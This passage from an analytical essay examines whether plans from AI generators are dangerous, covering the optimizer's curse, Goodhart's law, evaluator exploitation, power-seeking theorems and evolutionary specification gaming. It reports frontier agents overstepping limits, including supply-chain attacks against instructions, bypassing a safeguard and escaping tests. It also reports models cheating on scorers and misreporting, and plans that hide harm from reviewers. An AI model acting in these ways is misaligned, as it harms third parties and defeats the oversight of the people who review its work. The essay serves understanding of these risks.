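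## The case that it depends on how the plans are generated

The third view is that neither the plan nor the reviewer settles how dangerous the arrangement is, because the generator affects both how many harmful plans reach the reviewer and how many of them she can spot. Take the hospital's million plans again, with 1,000 harmful ones among them. The medical director would catch 900 of those, and she accepts 90% of ordinary sound plans. If only the generator changes, the risk changes a great deal:

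| How the generator picks plans | Risk of an accepted plan |
|---|---|
| One draft at random | 0.01% |
| Top ten by forecast fall in infections | 10% |
| Top ten by the director's predicted approval | 50% |

In the bottom row, half the plans on the list are harmful in ways she would miss and the other half are sound plans she likes, so she would accept any of them. The middle row assumes that the harms on her list are no harder to see than other harms. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they all describe one director and one pool of plans.

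The rows differ in what the generator scores and how strongly it optimizes. The kinds of plans it is allowed to output also matter. A generator that could only fill in a timetable for removing catheters couldn't propose a new records office, no matter what it scored or how long it searched.

### Why the winner disappoints

Part of the case is statistical and applies to anyone who scores many options and picks the best. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased (its errors average out to zero). A plan can rank first because it is good or because its estimate was too high, so the top plan's estimate tends to be too high more often than the others.

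*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in a few lines. Call the plan with the highest estimate W and the truly best plan B. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is no higher than B's. So W's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, so W's must average zero or more.

The size of the effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve). Smith and Winkler found that the winner is then overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average among three options, and by 1.54 among ten. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that puts the average for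 n options close to

(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This comes to 2.5 standard deviations among 100 options, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million.

Suppose each of the hospital's plans would actually cut infections by 30%, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest forecast will be about 38% among ten plans, 46% among 1,000, and 54% among a million. With a million plans, a health authority that wanted to halve its infections would think it had found a way, although every plan would cut them by only 30%.

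Overrating is worst when the options are equally good, because only forecast errors then separate their scores. When options differ, the best one often scores highest because it is better. Smith and Winkler tried three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. The best option won 73% of the time, and the average overrating fell from 0.85 with equal options to 0.54. The original paper gave the last figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Errors that the forecasts share also do less damage. If every forecast overestimates how quickly staff will adopt new habits, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays much the same.

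An overrated plan isn't necessarily a bad choice. In the simple case where every forecast is equally noisy, the top-scoring plan is still the best bet, and the authority only has to expect less from it. Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what you would have expected beforehand, and moving it further when estimates are noisier. This removes the average disappointment if you know how noisy the forecasts are and how much plans really vary. Ben-Haim objects that you have to get those probabilities from somewhere, and no hospital has carried out enough extreme plans to measure them.

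The curse is fairly mild when errors are normally distributed, because going from 1,000 plans to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations. For the chosen plan to be dangerous rather than just disappointing, the errors have to be of another kind.

### When the score stops tracking value

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished at least four ways a measure can fail when people optimize for it, and argued that the damage depends on how much power goes into the optimization.

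The mildest kind is called regressional, and it includes the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about AI systems that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be worse players than their height suggests, but height still helps. In the extremal kind, optimization goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. A candidate nearly nine feet tall, for example, may have trouble walking.

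*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) briefly describes two ways extremal failures can happen. In the first, the forecast leaves out a factor that hardly matters in ordinary plans but dominates in extreme ones. For example, an extra minute of hand-washing hardly delays a nurse, but forty extra washes a shift would leave patients waiting for their medicines. In the second, the system changes its behaviour at a point the forecast doesn't include. For example, a hospital can isolate more and more patients without much trouble until it runs out of single rooms and has to send ambulances elsewhere.

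The causal kind arises when a measure and a goal are correlated only because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a learned score that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for that score then produces answers that are longer but no better. In the adversarial kind, the system being scored manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper says this wasn't expected in its experiments because the models weren't powerful enough, and it warns against relying on its results once models are.

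How strongly a score can be optimized and still track true value depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a model in which each option's score is its true value plus an error. If the values and errors are both normally distributed, the link between score and value weakens among the top-scoring options, but extremely slowly. The link can reverse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. When the errors have a heavier tail than the values, higher scores among the top options go with lower true values.

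They drew a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors from this. If the score and the value have a correlation of 0.9 over all the options, the rule allows selecting no more narrowly than the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The hospital's generator keeps ten plans out of a million, which by the same rule would require a correlation within one part in ten billion of 1. By their rule for normal errors, a correlation of about 0.98 would be enough.

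These results assume that the errors are unrelated to how good an option is. If so, a plan that wins because of a huge error is harmful about as often as a random draft, so the search adds no benefit but also no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and there stronger optimization lowers the true value without limit. Plans that take control of the infection records fit this pattern, because they can set the recorded count to any number.

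*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a milder version, in which an AI agent had to sort items into nested groups and raise a measure of how alike the items in each group were. The agent raised the measure by making more and smaller groups, until the lowest levels held single items and nobody could use the result. Its developers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their usability criteria at once. The developers noticed the failure because the output was plainly useless, so the case is weak evidence about harms that are hard to see.

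No amount of optimization can make an error dangerous if it stays within a known small limit for every feasible option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error from one that looks small on tested examples. If every forecast were within 5 points of the truth, the top-scoring plan could be at most 10 points worse than the best one, however many plans the generator tried. But testing the forecasts on 1,000 ordinary plans wouldn't establish such a limit, because the winning plan may be unlike any of them.

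### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, considers systems in which one part proposes plans and aims only for the highest rating from another part, which evaluates them. If the plans are meant to produce diamonds, a plan can get a high rating either by leading to many diamonds or by causing the evaluator to misjudge it. The number of diamonds a plan can produce is limited, but a mistaken rating can be as high as the scale allows. A strong enough search will therefore select a plan that the evaluator misjudges.

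Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy cares about working hard. In the other, he cares only about doing what his mother would rate as working hard. At first the two behave alike. Then the second boy works out that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans keeping him near the teacher get slightly better ratings. When he becomes far more intelligent, he finds that if he writes strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, his model of his mother returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

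With normal errors, such a rating would practically never occur. Turner's argument therefore only works if the evaluator makes a few enormous mistakes and the search can reach them. He thinks any evaluator we could use would make such mistakes, whether it is a person, a model of a person or a formula that counts predicted diamonds. He agrees that a perfect evaluator would solve the problem in theory, but he doesn't expect anyone to build one.

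Turner blames the design, not planning itself, which people do all the time. He wrote that he usually considers at most three plans in a session, and that most of the work goes into determining which ones come to mind. In a later note, he added that if he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is using an evaluator without trying to exploit it. The problem arises when the rating is the main or only thing the system pursues.

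One commenter used an example to show how much the method of picking can matter. Suppose you want a long text praising a company. The commenter expected a reasonable essay if the language model GPT-3 wrote it in the usual way, but something like the word "good" repeated 600 times if you searched for the text with the highest rating. Quantilizers, which pick at random from a top fraction of the options, are meant to get some of the benefit of searching without going to that extreme.

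In the hospital, the argument applies most directly to a generator that ranks plans by predicted approval, because it exploits flaws in the medical director's own judgment. A generator that ranks plans by how much they are forecast to reduce infections exploits the forecasting model's mistakes instead. The director can still catch some of those mistakes, because the generator didn't optimize against her judgment.

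### An evaluator that can refuse

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the essay, doubted that a careful evaluator would be so easy to trick. Turner had imagined people spending 5,000 years judging a single plan, and argued that some plan would contain steps that impaired their minds and made them return a huge number. Dai replied that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers before looking at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could judge it safely, he would return an error code without reading it.

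Rohin Shah made a similar point about evaluators inside an AI system. The design might work if the evaluator can reflect on a plan and gives a low rating to any plan it can tell would trick or replace it. That depends on how good the evaluator is at noticing such plans, which Shah saw as a question of degree that Turner's argument hadn't settled.

Turner answered Dai that unless the whole procedure is perfectly robust, "you get hacked." Whether this is right depends on how strongly the generator selects for high ratings. Suppose 1,000 of the million hospital plans would trick the evaluator into rating them above every sound plan, and it spots 99% of them by reflecting, which leaves ten. If the generator picks a surviving plan at random, the chance of getting a trick falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. But if it shows the ten plans with the highest ratings, all ten will be tricks, just as they would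 have been without reflection. Reflection would have to catch practically every trick to protect against a search that strong, but catching most of them helps a lot against a weak one.

A plan can also trick an evaluator without doing harm. Another commenter thought that when the evaluator only judges plans inside the system, how easily it can be manipulated has little to do with whether the plans are dangerous. Turner replied that an evaluator can go wrong in far more ways in the real world than in a computer game. But he also expected that searching all plans for the one people's values rate highest would probably produce "some garbage plan" in which you lie twitching on the floor. A medical director would immediately reject such a plan.

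Dai pointed out that grantmakers receive many proposals from applicants who want their approval, and that they respond by making their review more robust instead of giving up on it. Turner agreed that they should, because the world already contains people who try to win them over. But he said it would be foolish to put such applicants inside a system you were designing from scratch.

Turner's alternative is a system that wants diamonds, or wants to work hard, and has no interest in ratings. When Dai asked how anyone would create a child who wants to work hard, Turner said he didn't know how to do it perfectly, but that it must be possible because some people care about working hard. He also admitted that a system of this kind with bad values would kill you. One commenter worried that planning may be too useful to give up, and that someone would then still have to find a way to get its benefits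 safely. Turner said he had no proposal for doing that.

### What it grants the other two views

Proponents of the third view accept much of the case that the danger lies in the plan. They agree that a search can select harmful plans before anyone reads them and without wanting anything, and that it can end up optimizing for a reviewer's approval too. They don't accept that most working plans are harmful regardless of what produced them, and they leave open Bensinger's premise that AI systems will pick plans much as a random draw would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a flawed score isn't enough to show that a disaster would be permanent, since one must also explain why people couldn't preserve or restore what matters.

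On this view, Karnofsky and Shah are right that a human chooser can remove most of the risk when the plans come from a weak search, or when the search optimizes something other than her approval. But it holds that her success rate depends on both her skill and the generator's design.

Someone who agrees with all of this can still expect disaster from the most ambitious tasks. If only a very strong search over a very wide range of outputs can find a plan that works for such a task, the safer ways of generating plans will fail.

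## How often successful plans contain harmful steps

Bensinger's argument holds only if harmful steps, not just instrumental subgoals, are common among plans that work. A hospital plan that includes a request for three more nurses and a bigger cleaning budget gathers resources without being harmful. If 80% of working plans gathered resources, and 2% of those did so harmfully, only 1.6% of working plans would be harmful for this reason.

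### Most of which plans?

You can turn any working plan into a new one by adding a pointless step, so every task that has a working plan has infinitely many. This means you can't find the share that are harmful by counting. Whether most working plans are harmful depends on how much weight you give each one.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle, to illustrate the problem. An equal-sided triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. The puzzle is to find how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

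- If you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the chance is 1/3.
- If you pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there, the chance is 1/2.
- If you pick the chord's midpoint at random from inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method is random, and you can only tell which one is right if you know how somebody is drawing the chords.

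Bensinger weights plans by length, but a plan's length depends on the language it is written in. "Take control of all records" might be 10 bits long in a language with a word for it and 30 bits long in a language without one. Each extra bit halves a plan's weight, so the choice of language changes this plan's weight by a factor of about a million.

Length can also refer to the algorithm that produces the plan. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on whether AI systems will pretend to share our aims, complained that discussions of "simplicity" in AI training are often vague about what is supposed to be simple. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down an algorithm. A short algorithm can produce very long plans, so a training process that favours short algorithms needn't favour short plans.

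Another way to weight plans is by how often a trained model would write them. You can estimate these weights by giving the model the same task many times. If it writes 300 hospital plans and none contains a harmful step, the true share of plans with harmful steps is probably below 1%. This result holds only for that model, task and set of instructions, and it changes if a search then picks the highest-scoring plans.

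You could instead weight plans by how often people would write them. Most hospital staff would suggest single rooms, cleaner hands and fewer catheters, and very few would begin by taking over the records office. This weighting works well for tasks that people have solved before. But Bensinger's claim is about unsolved tasks such as fast brain emulation, for which nobody has written a plan that we know would work.

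These weightings could give very different answers for the same plans. If every harmful plan were 20 bits shorter than a harmless counterpart, weighting by length would give harmful plans over 99.999% of the total weight. A trained model might still write only three harmful plans in every hundred working ones, and people might write one in a thousand. To judge a particular plan generator, we need to know the weights it gives to plans. Critics of Bensinger's essay pointed out that you can describe any generator as drawing plans at random with some weighting, so calling the draw random doesn't tell us how dangerous the generator is.

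### "Run this program"

One commenter on Bensinger's essay roughly agreed with his conclusion, but for a different reason. The commenter expected a short working plan to consist of running some dubious software and then following its instructions. The software would start an extremely intelligent AI, which would work out the rest. A few lines of code that start a vast search can be much shorter than a complete design for brain emulation, so a draw that favours short plans will favour this kind of plan.

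The commenter expected the new AI to take over the world, though not necessarily to kill everyone. They thought the argument was mostly circular, since it is meant to show why powerful AI is dangerous but relies on plans that are dangerous because they create a powerful AI. They also doubted that we can learn much from such strange plans about how AI will turn out in practice.

Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation. He preferred to say that the danger is in sequences of actions, because people who think of the program itself as dangerous tend to picture a lion in a cage. They may then assume that a program is safe as long as it can't act, and overlook what happens when people follow its advice.

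For a human chooser, though, it matters a lot which explanation is right. A medical director could refuse every plan that tells her to run unexplained software and obey it, and she could spot such plans without special skill. If they account for most of the danger in Bensinger's draw, this rule would remove most of it. We don't know how many of the remaining plans would be harmful. And if Soares is right that plans for messy tasks tend to put some reasoning system in charge, the rule may leave her with nothing to approve on the hardest tasks.

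### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A mathematical result seems to support Bensinger. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is best for most goals.

The analysis uses a Markov decision process, a standard simplified model of the world. An agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing an action in each one, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The optimal policy collects the most reward in the long run, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 setting how much later rewards count.

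Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V*(s, γ) − R(s)).

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

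The main idea of the proof is to swap rewards between states. Suppose the road to the left leads to one final state and the road to the right leads to nine, and all ten have different rewards. Whenever the left state has the highest reward, you can swap its reward with that of a state on the right, and going right becomes best. So at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour right as favour left, and in this example left is best in only a tenth of them. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense, counting over all the ways to rearrange the same rewards among the states.

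Shutdown often leads to a single final state, while an agent that stays on can still reach many others. So an agent that maximizes its average reward should avoid shutdown under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to "game over", but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

The proof applies only when the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow the other. It covers only optimal policies in finite worlds where the agent can see everything relevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that agents lack some information in most real tasks, and that even policies with superhuman performance are rarely optimal, but they expected their main conclusions to carry over. They conjectured but did not prove that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Their count gives every arrangement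 of rewards the same weight, although designers usually try to choose a good one.

The action that leads to more power isn't always the best one, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is best twice as often as the first. The same numbers arise if a north road leads to all three towns in a region, and a direct road leads to only two of them but gets there sooner. Two times out of three, the best town is on the direct road, and going north would be a detour. Taking over the hospital's records could also be a detour if nurses can simply start taking catheters out a day earlier.

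The theorems don't show that most working plans for a given goal seek power. Turner and colleagues vary the goal and look at the best policy for each one, whereas Bensinger keeps one goal and varies the plan. Suppose 100 hospital plans would halve infections. The best one, which cuts recorded infections most, starts by seizing the records, and the other 99 are harmless. The theorems therefore matter more for a generator that searches for the best plan than for one that draws from all working plans. Even then, they don't establish whether cutting infections is one of the goals for which seizing control is best.

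A written plan also differs from a policy. An optimal policy has to include an action for the state in which the medical director tries to cancel the project, and that action might be to prevent her from doing so. A twelve-step plan for cleaner wards needn't mention cancellation, and if she cancels it, the staff just stop work on it.

### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow started from the same kind of uncertainty about goals but found much less reason to worry. He imagined a perfectly rational superintelligence, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices she would tend to make.

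In a one-off decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if the choice is between seizing resources and leaving them alone. With more than two options, some can be more likely than others. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, Sia has about a 38% chance of preferring the one that leaves least to chance, and about 33% and 29% chances of preferring the other two. He also found that Sia will often tend to keep her current desires, and that she will tend to choose options that give her more choices later. But he found no general tendency towards survival, better technology or more resources.

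The tendency towards more choices resembles the result Turner and colleagues proved. Suppose Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for one of nine later prizes. If her desires depend only on which prize she gets, she has a 90% chance of waiting. Gallow warned against reading this as caution. The same tendency favours pulling the trigger in Russian roulette if every round gives the survivor another choice and the safe option ends the game.

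He also thought people confuse what would be useful to have with what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, since that would take too much time. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources will delay the delivery.

An outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

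A defender of Bensinger could reply that the health authority chooses the plan generator's score rather than drawing it at random, and might choose one that counts only infections. Gallow values his time, so he doesn't pursue a billion dollars, but such a score gives no weight to the clerks' time or the patients' privacy. If seizing the records improves the forecast even slightly, the plan that includes it ranks higher.

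I think this reply works for steps that do improve the forecast, but Gallow's point about drawbacks still matters. Taking over an office uses up months of a one-year plan and makes enemies, either of which could lower the forecast. Such steps are more likely to improve the forecast when a task is long and very hard, as Bensinger's is.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to the criticism, added that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. A country can seek power without obliterating its rivals, partly because it may care at least a little about their people. A generator that scores only infections gives no weight to other harms to people unless somebody adds them to the score.

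### Many bad solutions that training doesn't find

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a similar argument, described in Carlsmith's report, about AI systems with hidden goals. According to that argument, training seems likely to produce a hidden goal, because many different hidden goals would lead a system to behave well during training, while only a few goals are the ones its developers want.

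They answered by applying the same reasoning to a case where we know the result. Researchers trained a neural network to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs, and the network saw the answers to only 992. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of those functions give wrong answers to the other problems. By the counting argument, the network should have failed on new problems, but networks trained this way learn to solve them.

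Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad solutions exist by deliberately training networks that did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Belrose and Pope concluded that we can't infer how likely training is to find a bad solution from how many exist.

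Belrose and Pope also described a hospital planner much like the health authority's. A language model writes N plans for an operation, a second program estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a huge N, they expected the system to pick a silly plan, such as one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrators into cancelling all future surgery. The second program learned from old medical plans, and words about cleaning probably lower its estimate more than words about blackmail do.

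That is reassuring only if the second program judges how a plan looks, in which case any surgeon reviewing the plan would notice that nobody ever operates. A generator that forecasts a plan's actual effects could correctly predict that controlling the records will lower the infection count. The plan would then win, and it might look perfectly sensible to a reviewer.

In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes replied that counting goes wrong only if you count the wrong things. Suppose a computer has 120 bits of memory. A 100-bit program leaves 20 bits that can take any value, so about a million ways of filling the memory run that program, while only one way runs a program that needs all 120 bits. If you count ways to fill the memory instead of functions, simple programs account for far more of the total, so it is not surprising that a network learns the general rule for addition.

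This reply answers the addition example for Bensinger's draw, because his draw already favours short plans, but it doesn't show that trained models choose plans in the same way. Showing that would require counting the settings of real networks, and people willing to do so have admitted that nobody understands those settings well enough.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* treats a count as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how people actually train AI systems. Its analogy is a count of all possible animals at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any of which have legs, even though evolution produced legs repeatedly. One commenter suggested, using admittedly made-up odds, that a random superintelligent network might have less than one chance in 10^9,000 of being friendly, but that training on human text could raise this to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%.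 If those odds are even roughly right, whether a network is friendly depends almost entirely on its training.

### What current agents do

Recent tests show how often some AI systems take harmful steps that nobody asked for. These systems acted on their own rather than submitting plans for a person to review, so the tests don't show how often plans are harmful.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The software it attacked was outside the scope of the test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.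 When AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for approval gives little protection if no person reads the request and makes the decision.

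These figures show that a model can often take a harmful route that nobody requested, but they don't show that most successful plans are harmful. Even 29.2% is well below half, and it is a share of all runs, including those in which the model failed at its task. The tasks were also security tests, where attacking computers is part of the job, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

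The rate also varies widely with the task. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation with 54,218 tasks that recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. One flag was for altering a script to get around a safeguard. Astra's rate was about one flag in 1,600 tasks, or 0.06%, nearly 500 times lower than AISI's figure. The tests counted different things, so neither figure is the model's true rate of harmful steps.

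In another of its tests, UK AISI gave agents access to the live internet and found unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI noted that the instructions hadn't explained how the agents could and couldn't use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. A rate like this depends partly on how clearly people wrote the task.

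In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by autonomous AI agents. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal security tests. UK AISI reports that models have also tried to break into testing systems to find the program that scores them. Learning how the scorer works would help with almost any scored task, so it looks like the kind of instrumental subgoal Bensinger describes.

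It isn't clear how often the same models would put such steps in a written plan. They might leave the steps out because a reader would object, and they might still take them once they could act. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, that models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention it. If models take harmful steps that their written plans omit, counting the harmful steps in those plans will give too low a rate.

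A direct test of Bensinger's premise would give models and experienced staff the same tasks, from easy to very hard. Raters who didn't know who had written each plan would mark every step that gained more resources or control than the task needed. They would report results separately for the plans that would probably work. If 1% of people's plans and 3% of a model's contained such steps, the test would need about 800 plans from each to detect the difference reliably. The raters would also need a clear rule for how much is too much, or they would mark a request for three more nurses the same way as a takeover of the records office.

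## Plans from pure search compared with plans shaped by the planner's own goals

How hard it will be for the hospital's medical director to find the harm in a plan depends on how the harm got there. She couldn't learn that from even an accurate count of harmful plans. The harm may be there because the score didn't account for it, because she is unlikely to notice it, or because it serves one of the generator's own goals.

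A person reviewing AI plans might read the same instruction, such as "move all infection records into one office", from three different kinds of planner. A pure search could propose it because it lowers the recorded count. A search for plans the reviewer will approve could propose it because it sounds like good administration. A planner with the goal of staying in use could propose it because an office full of records will need a planning system. Following the instruction would do the same damage in each case, but what the reviewer learns by asking about it or sending the plan back will depend on the kind of planner.

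### Harm that the score ignores

A pure search has no mechanism for hiding harms. If a plan lowers the infection count by turning away very sick patients, it gets the same score whether this appears in the first line or the last.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who breed computer programs, robots and simulated creatures. These researchers usually use pure search, in which they copy the highest-scoring candidates, make small random changes to the copies, and score those.

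One such system, GenProg, repairs faulty software by looking for a version that passes a set of tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers came out in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of a quirk in the tests, all the candidates then got perfect scores. GenProg had nothing to protect, though we would call this destroying evidence if a person did it. The researchers found the cause by looking at the programs.

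A reviewer who sees only the forecast can miss a harm even when nobody hid it. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. Designs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator reported no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt got suspicious because the results were too good for such a hard problem.

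Experts often catch this kind of harm. An evolved lens system met its formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A search for underground rock layouts produced some that scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert rejected them as absurd. Lehman and colleagues explain that scores often omit what experts know implicitly and never thought to write down. A medical director has a lot of this knowledge.

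But some side effects are hard to find even when nothing hides them. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1997) describes Adrian Thompson's search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a chip whose cells can be rewired by software, and the circuit could use 100 cells and no clock. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible. The search kept 50 designs at a time and tested each on the real chip for about five seconds. Each design's score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The search ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks.

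From about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts and needed only 32 cells. Some of these cells had no path connecting them to the output, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson froze one of them at a constant value. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit was never scored on whether it worked in other conditions, and Lehman and colleagues add that it worked only at the temperature of the lab and relied on quirks of that particular chip.

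An engineer reading the circuit diagram would have crossed out the unconnected cells as useless. Thompson learned that they mattered by freezing cells and testing again. His automatic test still missed some cells whose effects were tiny individually but noticeable together. He had to watch the output on a screen for several minutes after each change. A hospital plan with fifty small changes to forms and rotas could be just as hard to check by reading.

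These cases don't show how often pure search goes wrong, since Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions.

### Harm that the reviewer is likely to miss

Suppose the generator ranks plans by the chance that the medical director will approve them, and three of its drafts are as follows:

- Refuse admission to patients likely to bring in infections. Predicted approval: 5%.
- Introduce a "ward readiness score" that patients must meet before admission. Very sick patients never meet it. Predicted approval: 85%.
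- Use more single rooms and take catheters out a day earlier. Predicted approval: 80%.

The readiness score plan ranks first. It turns away the same patients as the lowest-ranked plan, but the director is less likely to notice. The generator only has to predict correctly that she likes plans of this kind. It doesn't need to represent the harm, and nobody wrote the plan to deceive her. This is an example of Turner's point about searches that exploit an evaluator's mistakes, with the director as the evaluator.

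The earlier figure of 50% for a generator that ranks by approval assumed that it predicts her perfectly, so that she catches none of the harms on her list. A real prediction would be rougher. Suppose concealment cuts the share of harmful plans she catches from 90% to 20%, and she still accepts 90% of the sound ones. Out of 100 plans from such lists, 50 harmful and 50 sound, she accepts 40 harmful plans and 45 sound ones. The risk of an accepted plan is

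0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4 / 0.85 = 47%.

Without concealment, the chance that she chose a harmful plan was 10%, and it would be 50% if she picked from the list without reading. With concealment, adding a second reviewer with the same success rates and independent mistakes would lower the chance only to 44%. An authority that accepted ten of these plans would almost certainly carry out a harmful one.

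This doesn't take much selection. The director would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful plans in the pool and miss 100. If five harmful plans make the list and she catches 20% of them, the list holds one of the 900 and four of the 100. A harmful plan she would miss is then 36 times as likely to make the list as one she would catch. By comparison, a plan containing a harm was about a thousand times as likely to make the original list as one without.

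In Charles Ofria's experiment, another of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected, a check meant as a safeguard led to concealment. Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to stop mutations from speeding up the copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test had always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognize them and stop copying until the test was over.

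Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising. Programs could copy faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the normal environment. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

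These programs had no knowledge of Ofria. His check deleted the mutants that revealed their speed, so those that didn't reveal it multiplied. A medical director reads far fewer plans than the number of mutants his system tested, so selection through her own decisions would be much slower. But developers could train a generator on many thousands of past approvals before she used it. There is also experimental evidence on language models trained for human approval.

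Ofria's programs behaved well under test and differently elsewhere, although they were not pursuing anything. The same pattern in a planner therefore does not prove that it has goals.

### Harm that serves the planner

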